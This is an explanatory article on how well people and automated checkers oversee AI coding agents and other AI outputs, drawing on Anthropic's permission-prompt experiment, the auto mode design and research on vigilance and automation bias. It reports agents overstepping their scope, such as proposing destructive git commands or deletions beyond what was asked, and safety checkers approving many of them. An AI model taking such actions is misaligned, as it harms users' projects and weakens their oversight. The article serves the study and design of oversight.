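Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that can replace most permission prompts, and it blocked 937 of them (89%).

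Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had also reviewed every command, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They were less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed (5%) than those it blocked (15%).

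Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many repeated requests. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

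Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption. It announced these results to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The numbers are specific enough to take seriously, but another group should repeat the experiment.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no work of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting a real project. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often subtler.

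The published results also do not include the false override rate for either the testers or the check. Anthropic has published a false-alarm rate for the check, but it comes from different data.

People have done much better in experiments where dangerous requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven about 60% of the time and allowed the actions that the task required 94% of the time. Only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 79% refused a public post saying that the user was travelling.

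Similarly, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), reviewers given a conventional prompt stopped 45% of unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw just one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones. This difference in how often danger appeared may explain much of the gap in results, but the participants and tasks also differed. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, too few to tire of them as a developer might.

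### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click through without reading. The rate alone can't show this, but the experiment suggests that Anthropic is right.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those five and approve the other 99.5%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, which could include all five dangerous ones or none of them. Measuring how many dangerous requests a reviewer catches therefore requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

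By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they do read some of what the agent shows them. But people can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore reflects what users are deciding in each dialog as well as how carefully they read it.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience.

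Switching off approval prompts can be reasonable on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it, but it is also involved in many accidents. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports and found 80 in which automatic approval contributed to the problem and 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information.

### The automated check in Claude Code

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. Anthropic explains how the software handles each action:

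1. It immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project, which the developer can inspect and reverse later.
3. A separate AI model checks everything else, including most shell commands. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first answer is to block, the model examines the action again and reasons step by step before it decides.
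5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running unattended, it stops.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive argument from the agent can't affect its decision.

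In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial examples) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. This is more than a change of threshold, because for the overeager actions the two stages together are also better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. The measure of that ability in signal detection theory, d′, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6.

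The 17% figure is the closest to real use, because the actions came from sessions in which Anthropic's own employees had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. But it amounts to only about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier set of changes, and hasn't necessarily agreed to have the project's shared history overwritten.

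An independent test produced much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks, many of them vaguely worded, such as a request to delete old experiment files that didn't say whose. The agent proposed 24 actions beyond the permitted scope, and the check approved 13 (54%). It also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions (37%). When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions again, the check missed 10 on one occasion and 16 on another.

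The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Misses fell to 8% and false alarms to 2%. Across the three products they tested, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's earlier results, so the checks had no access to those rules.

The owner of the files would often know such a rule without being told, so a person who reads the prompt can catch some errors that the check can't. Yang and colleagues did not test whether people read the prompt.

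Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but developers choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which alone could produce a gap.

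Despite these results, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers use) themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured what testers did with an ordinary stream of prompts. An engineer who reviews three commands before a database migration has far more reason to read each one, though nobody has measured how many errors such an engineer would catch.

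### Reviewing code written by agents

Developers also review the code an agent writes, usually as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project. A reviewer can approve the request, ask for changes or just leave comments. Reviewers can take hours, since the code normally doesn't enter the project until someone accepts it.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined how 400 people reviewed agent-written pull requests in public software projects over about seven months. Each had reviewed at least ten, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The researchers sorted the reviews into ten bands according to how much experience the reviewer had with agents' code at the time:

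| | Least experience | Most experience |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comments fell by 22% as approvals rose. Approvals rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when the researchers compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

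The reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more. All the main agents received updates in 2025, and better code deserves more approvals. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval and that the calendar date added little to the prediction, which counts against this explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

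Alternatively, reviewers may have had too much to do. A growing backlog would explain the longer waits, and a tired reviewer might clear it by approving more. However, slower reviews were not significantly more likely to end in approval.

Yu and colleagues favour a third explanation, habituation, in which people inspect code less closely after many good experiences. They point out that comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because good code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The study didn't measure how many bugs the code contained, so it can't show whether reviewers missed more of them. A better test would count the faults that later turned up in approved code.

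### How developers decide what to read

In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

People also limit the attention they give to permission prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

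Most people try to focus on the riskiest requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if they can recognise a risky request at a glance. However, a third admitted they become less careful over time, and some interviewees stop reading when a deadline is close. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

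The developers were describing their own habits, and people may overestimate how careful they are. Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous one. The two figures come from different groups, and a developer can read a command carefully without realising what it will do.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully review most or all agent-written code often approve at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers, the share was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code can't replace checking the actions, because a command may delete a database or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

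Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Hearing about such problems probably doesn't make people careless; heavy users may be more likely both to hear about them and to tire of prompts. However, the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

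Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed the result:

- **They check the plan.** If the plan looks right, they assume that the agent followed it.
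- **They check the tests.** If the code passes its tests, they assume that it is correct.
- **They skim.** They glance at summaries, file names or the agent's reasoning and look for anything odd.
- **They trust the agent in unfamiliar areas.** One developer who did not know a software library said he usually had to trust the model's use of it.

Each shortcut saves time but can miss problems. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests detect only the faults that someone thought to test for. Developers who skim tend to notice what looks strange, so they may miss a destructive command that looks ordinary, such as `git reset --hard`. Those who trust the agent in unfamiliar areas skip the check where they are least able to spot an error. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now work for much longer, so live monitoring would take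 more of a developer's time, and each final review has more to cover.

Claude Code's users reject many plans but few commands, perhaps partly because they concentrate on agreeing on the approach and then let the agent carry it out. This can prevent a lot of wasted work, but a plan may leave out a dangerous command. For example, a plan to "tidy up the repository" may not mention the command that deletes the repository.

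In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers' most common reason for stepping in was also that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, and developers may also fail to notice many of them.

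## Why do people miss errors they could have caught?

Reviewers often miss errors they have the knowledge and time to catch. A radiologist might overlook a tumour they would have found working alone, and a programmer might approve a command even though they know what it does. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1940s. Some causes keep people from looking at the evidence, some change how much evidence they need before they act, and some weaken their ability to judge it.

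### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They had extensive training and strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

In Mackworth's "clock test", published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the rare times it jumped two steps at once. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written for research on tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the total loss came within the first 15 minutes.

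*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Employers are therefore unlikely to reduce missed errors much by telling reviewers to concentrate.

The clock test is more like takeover than prior approval. Uber's operator in Tempe had almost nothing to do while waiting for a rare emergency, whereas a radiologist has to deal with every draft. But people can also gradually stop thinking about requests even when they answer every one, as the falling refusals among Anthropic's testers suggest.

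During a long watch, people may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. Two teams reached opposite conclusions about this in 1963, and psychologists still disagree. The question is hard to settle because some people stop looking. Daydreaming reduces reports of both real and false signals, and so does becoming more cautious while still watching carefully.

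### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022).

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a similar result among professionals reading mammograms, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to bored volunteers. They missed cancers when only 1% of cases had one, but found the same cancers when half of the cases did. Low motivation is an unlikely explanation, because they believed that they were examining real patients in the 1% condition, while the other condition was obviously an experiment.

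The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Asking several people doesn't always prevent missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people who label data for AI systems. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of items contained one. Combining more people's answers did not reduce these misses, because a majority vote fails if most voters make the same mistake.

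In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no clear advantage over novices.

The true effect may be smaller than the average in these experiments. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. The effect was also larger when participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Few reviewers of AI outputs get feedback that quickly.

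Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a simpler explanation. They asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when the T was rare. If this holds for more complicated work, many reviewers miss rare errors because their minds wander, rather than because they judged the evidence too weak.

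### How the best threshold depends on the error rate

Signal detection theory explains why a reviewer might catch fewer errors even with perfect concentration. Their ability to tell errors from correct outputs (d′) can stay the same while their threshold, the amount of evidence they require before overriding, rises.

To minimise the total cost of their mistakes, the reviewer should override an output when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one:

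β = (share of correct outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a miss)

If the evidence follows the standard bell curves, this threshold produces the following rates:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β ÷ d′)

false override rate = Φ(−d′/2 − ln β ÷ d′)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the results are:

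| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss, compared with a false override | β | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The same | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | The same | 49 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 50 times as high | 0.98 | 84% | 16% |

In the second row, β is 98 ÷ 2 = 49, and its logarithm is 3.89. The catch rate is Φ(1 − 3.89/2), or Φ(−0.95), which is 17%. The reviewer is just as skilled as in the first row but needs much stronger evidence.

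This can be the right choice. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong. With the stricter threshold, the reviewer misses about 17 errors and overrides about two correct outputs. With the threshold from the first row, the reviewer would miss only three errors but override about 155 correct outputs. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, about 18 mistakes are much better than 159.

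But an overlooked haemorrhage does far more harm than a needless second look. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false override, the reviewer should accept about 158 false overrides to catch 17 of the 20 errors. An employer who complains about each false override encourages reviewers to raise their threshold again and miss more errors.

Many reviewers are less able to tell correct outputs from wrong ones than the reviewer in the example. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts recognised 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. If 2% of outputs were wrong, and missing an error were as bad as objecting to a correct output, a reviewer with that d′ who used the best threshold for objecting would catch only about 0.2% of the errors and would do almost as well by accepting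 everything.

### What happens when the AI improves

The same formula implies that a more accurate AI can lower the catch rate. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who gives both mistakes equal weight:

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | Outputs still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.48% |

The final results improve, but the reviewer contributes less and less. At an error rate of 0.5%, they remove only one error in 20.

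Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, considers how long a worker should spend checking an AI's drafts. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average and fixing it takes 10, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. If the AI makes an error in 10% of its drafts, the worker should spend about 12 minutes on each and will catch about 92% of the errors. With errors in 2% of drafts, the worker should spend about 4 minutes on each and will catch about 58%. The more accurate AI saves time, but 0.85% of the finished documents contain an error in both cases. Once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves.

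Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When its instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. It let none through when it knew the true rate.

Experiments with people only partly support the prediction. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A computer recommended one of the vehicles, and was right on 65% of the missions for some people and 90% for others. Among people who had a detailed display of the computer's calculations, those with the less reliable computer rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, while those with the more reliable one rejected 65%.

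With a simpler display, reliability made no clear difference, and the overall effect could be due to chance. Even the better computer was unreliable on one mission in ten, so the experiment can't show how people respond to an AI that is wrong once in 200 outputs.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites another experiment that fits the prediction. People detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, but even then they detected fewer than people doing the task manually. The studies of AI agents also fit the prediction, although they differed in other ways besides how common unsafe requests were.

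### Trusting the machine too much

Rarity and boredom also affect people who search without a machine. An AI adds another difficulty by supplying an answer that people may trust too much. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed experiments on two forms of this problem, which researchers had usually studied separately.

**Complacency** means monitoring a machine less closely than its risks justify. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A radiologist who is also answering the phone may therefore check an AI draft less thoroughly than someone in a quiet laboratory.

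**Automation bias** means following a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. If the AI marks nothing on a scan, a radiologist with automation bias may see a suspicious shadow on the left lung and dismiss it because the AI didn't mark it. A complacent radiologist may not examine that lung. More time to look might help the complacent radiologist, but not necessarily the one who has already seen the shadow.

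Dentists seem to treat an AI's silence as evidence too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* tested how well they found early decay between teeth:

| | Decay found without AI | Decay found with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental radiologists | 78% | 70% | 9% | 6% |
| General dentists | 72% | 64% | 8% | 3% |
| Dental students | 59% | 60% | 5% | 3% |

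The radiologists' figures give a d′ of about 2.1 with and without the AI, so they could tell decayed teeth from healthy ones equally well, but with the AI they needed more evidence to report decay. The AI itself found only 55% of the decay, so if the radiologists mainly wanted to miss nothing, they were too easily swayed when it didn't flag a tooth. The drop from 78% to 70% could partly be due to chance.

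### Seeing the answer first

A reviewer who reads the AI's answer before examining the evidence may never form an independent opinion. This influence of the first answer on later judgement is called anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people agree with an AI more often when they see its decision before making their own.

In an experiment by Kunar, a computer highlighted areas of a mammogram that were likely to contain cancer. Participants who searched the image before seeing the highlighting missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw it from the start, and raised no more false alarms. But deciding first gave the radiologists in Milan little protection, and anchoring can't explain why they dropped correct answers they had already given. They may have thought the AI was more likely to be right.

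*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and participants who saw its output adopted the wrong answers more often than not. One form of help, "top-2 assistance", raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions that the AI got right. On the questions that it got wrong, where people needed to correct it, the gain was only 5.3 points and could be due to chance.

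### Mistaking good writing for accuracy

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that its answers were accurate. This shortcut is often reasonable with human authors, because someone who writes a clear, well-organised report has probably taken care over the facts too. A garbled sentence is likewise a good reason to look more closely.

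A language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so fluency makes every output look more trustworthy without helping the reviewer spot the wrong ones. For example, a doctor checking whether "OM" was correctly expanded to "osteomyelitis" can't tell from how well the sentence around it is written.

### Losing skill through disuse

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to recognise an error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators' skills and awareness decline, which leaves them least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

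Unlike the rarity of errors, loss of skill lowers d′, the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. If a reviewer's d′ falls from 2 to 1.5 and they still override 16% of correct outputs, the share of errors they catch drops from 84% to 69%.

In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Elnaeem (2026) counts this "deskilling" among the main risks of AI for sonographers, the specialists who perform ultrasound scans. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking long-term use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. They also mention early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions, though that doesn't show that the writers became worse at spotting errors. A more direct test would compare how well reviewers work without AI before and after months of using it.

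Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. Elnaeem describes a study in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 patients after a short course. With AI guiding their movements, they obtained images good enough for several basic judgements in 98.8% of cases. This could help patients where sonographers are scarce. But a nurse who has only scanned with guidance has had little chance to learn what to do when the guidance is wrong.

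### A bias or a sensible use of effort?

Researchers disagree about whether inattention to a reliable machine is a flaw in human thinking. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* calls the effect of rarity "probably adaptive" in most natural settings, because caution about reporting rare events is usually wise. Gegoff and colleagues note that some theorists take the same view of people who check a machine less after it has worked well for a long time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* adds that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks. For example, a doctor who spends less time checking a good AI's drafts can spend more time with patients.

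*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring that falls below a normative rate and leads to failures. By this definition, a low catch rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is doing anything wrong. To call a reviewer complacent, someone has to work out how much checking the task deserves, which depends on how often errors occur and how much harm a missed error would do.

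Reviewers may judge both of these badly. In Lijo's example, underestimating the AI's error rate does more harm than overestimating it. If the true rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who underestimates it by a factor of ten spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but the extra missed errors make the total loss 33.5 minutes greater. A worker who overestimates the rate by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes.

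A reviewer's experience is a poor guide to how low an AI's error rate is. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors. Drafts approved without checking don't count, because they could contain errors that nobody noticed.

The effort of checking and the harm from missed errors also fall on different people. A radiologist spends the time, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed cancer. A reviewer can therefore use their own effort sensibly and still check less than the patient would want. In that case, the problem is that the employer has given the reviewer too little time or reason to check, not that the reviewer is misjudging the evidence.

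But some findings are hard to explain as a sensible use of effort. Mackworth's volunteers did no better when someone urged them to pay attention, so they may not have been able to control their concentration. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. If people were saving their attention for where they needed it, their minds should have wandered less when the automation failed more often.

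Experiments could separate these explanations by telling reviewers the AI's true error rate or changing the penalty for missing an error. Reviewers who were sensibly saving effort should then check more when errors are common or the penalty is high. If they still miss as many errors, they probably need something other than better information or stronger incentives.

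## What does the reviewer need to see?

A reviewer needs evidence that makes an output quicker to check than to produce. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the AI saves no time, and a busy reviewer will be tempted to skip the check. For an output that the reviewer either accepts or redoes from scratch, review saves labour only if:

time to check + share rejected × time to produce < time to produce

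If a report takes 10 minutes to write and the reviewer rejects a fifth of the AI's drafts, each check must take less than 8 minutes for the drafts to save time. The limit is higher if the reviewer can repair a bad draft instead of starting again.

### Quotations, diagnoses and summaries

Suppose an AI searches a 300-page contract for the notice period and displays the relevant clause beside its answer. Finding the clause might take a lawyer half an hour, but reading it takes ten seconds. (The lawyer would still have to search for a later amendment that changes it.)

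A diagnosis is often harder to check, because confirming that a head CT shows no bleeding means reading the whole scan.

A reviewer can rule out omissions in a summary only by reading the original. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated patient record, while GPT-4 summarised one in 16 seconds. A doctor who checks the summary fully still has to read the whole record, so the only time saved is the time spent writing.

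Omissions are more common than hallucinations. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 pieces of feedback from 10 physicians, who reported missing information more often. They could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true number was probably higher.

A doctor without time to check the whole note can first check for the details most likely to be missing. In the notes examined in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the software most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms patients described.

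### Explanations that people can verify

Many AI systems explain their answers, but *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports that there is a way through, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds to see whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through, but it gives the person a reason to look for one themselves.

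Suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The highlighting may accurately show how the AI reached its answer. But the review might end by calling the film terrible, and the reader would have to read all of it to find out.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people got the same result when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. Some answers, such as a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, can't be verified in advance with any explanation.

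### Written explanations and links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and source links separately. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of them wrong. The results give both a catch rate and a false override rate:

| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
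|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But people caught 23.1% of wrong answers when they saw an explanation with the sources, down from 31.8% with sources alone.

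However, the explanation also reduced false overrides. If a missed error and a false override are equally bad, then on these figures sources alone are better than sources with an explanation only when the AI is wrong more than 43% of the time. If a missed error is ten times as bad, sources alone are better when the AI is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

Explanations that contradicted themselves did help people catch errors. One explanation from Theta put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People caught 30.3% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since readers could check the contradiction on the spot.

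Sources help mainly if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. Across all questions, those who opened a source took about twice as long (2.11 minutes versus 1.08). More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

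The links that AI models cite now often work. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), only one of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 failed, although 19.2% of those from Llama 4 Maverick did. But a working link can lead to an unsuitable page or one that doesn't support the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined citations from ten models and found that up to 90% of users encountered at least one such misleading citation.

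Showing reviewers the relevant passage saves them from searching a long page for it. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (2026), clinicians could click on any sentence of a summary to see the source text for it, and they said this made checking easier. The study did not measure how many errors they caught.

Reviewers can also be wrong about whether a tool saves them effort. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, 87.5% of physicians expected checkable summaries to make them faster, but the summaries did not save a statistically significant amount of time. The researchers suggest that their test underestimated the benefit, because doctors at work return to the same record many times.

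Even perfect links leave omissions uncovered, because a missing sentence has no link to click.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that 85% of the answers with a score of 85% are correct. Suppose an AI produces 900 outputs with a score of 99% and 100 with a score of 80%. If the scores are calibrated, the first group contains about 9 errors and the second about 20. A reviewer who checks only the second group reads a tenth of the outputs and sees 69% of the errors. But if only 95% of the first group is correct, it contains 45 errors, and the same reviewer sees 31% of the total.

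*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such scores. The researchers showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that recommended a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which they had been assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

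On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The label therefore influenced their ratings as much as the answer's correctness did, so a misplaced "high confidence" could cancel out their own doubts. Both effects were small, even though some low-confidence labels were as explicit as "30%".

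One reason may be that people differ on what a confidence score means. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some read it as the probability that the answer was right and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Someone who reads the score this way will check less than its designers intended.

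### Heatmaps on medical images

Image-reading AI often comes with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer. US regulators have encouraged developers to make AI reasoning visible so that clinicians can spot flaws in it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how AI predictions affect clinicians' diagnoses. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure, using a chest X-ray, symptoms and test results. Each clinician assessed two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

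| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

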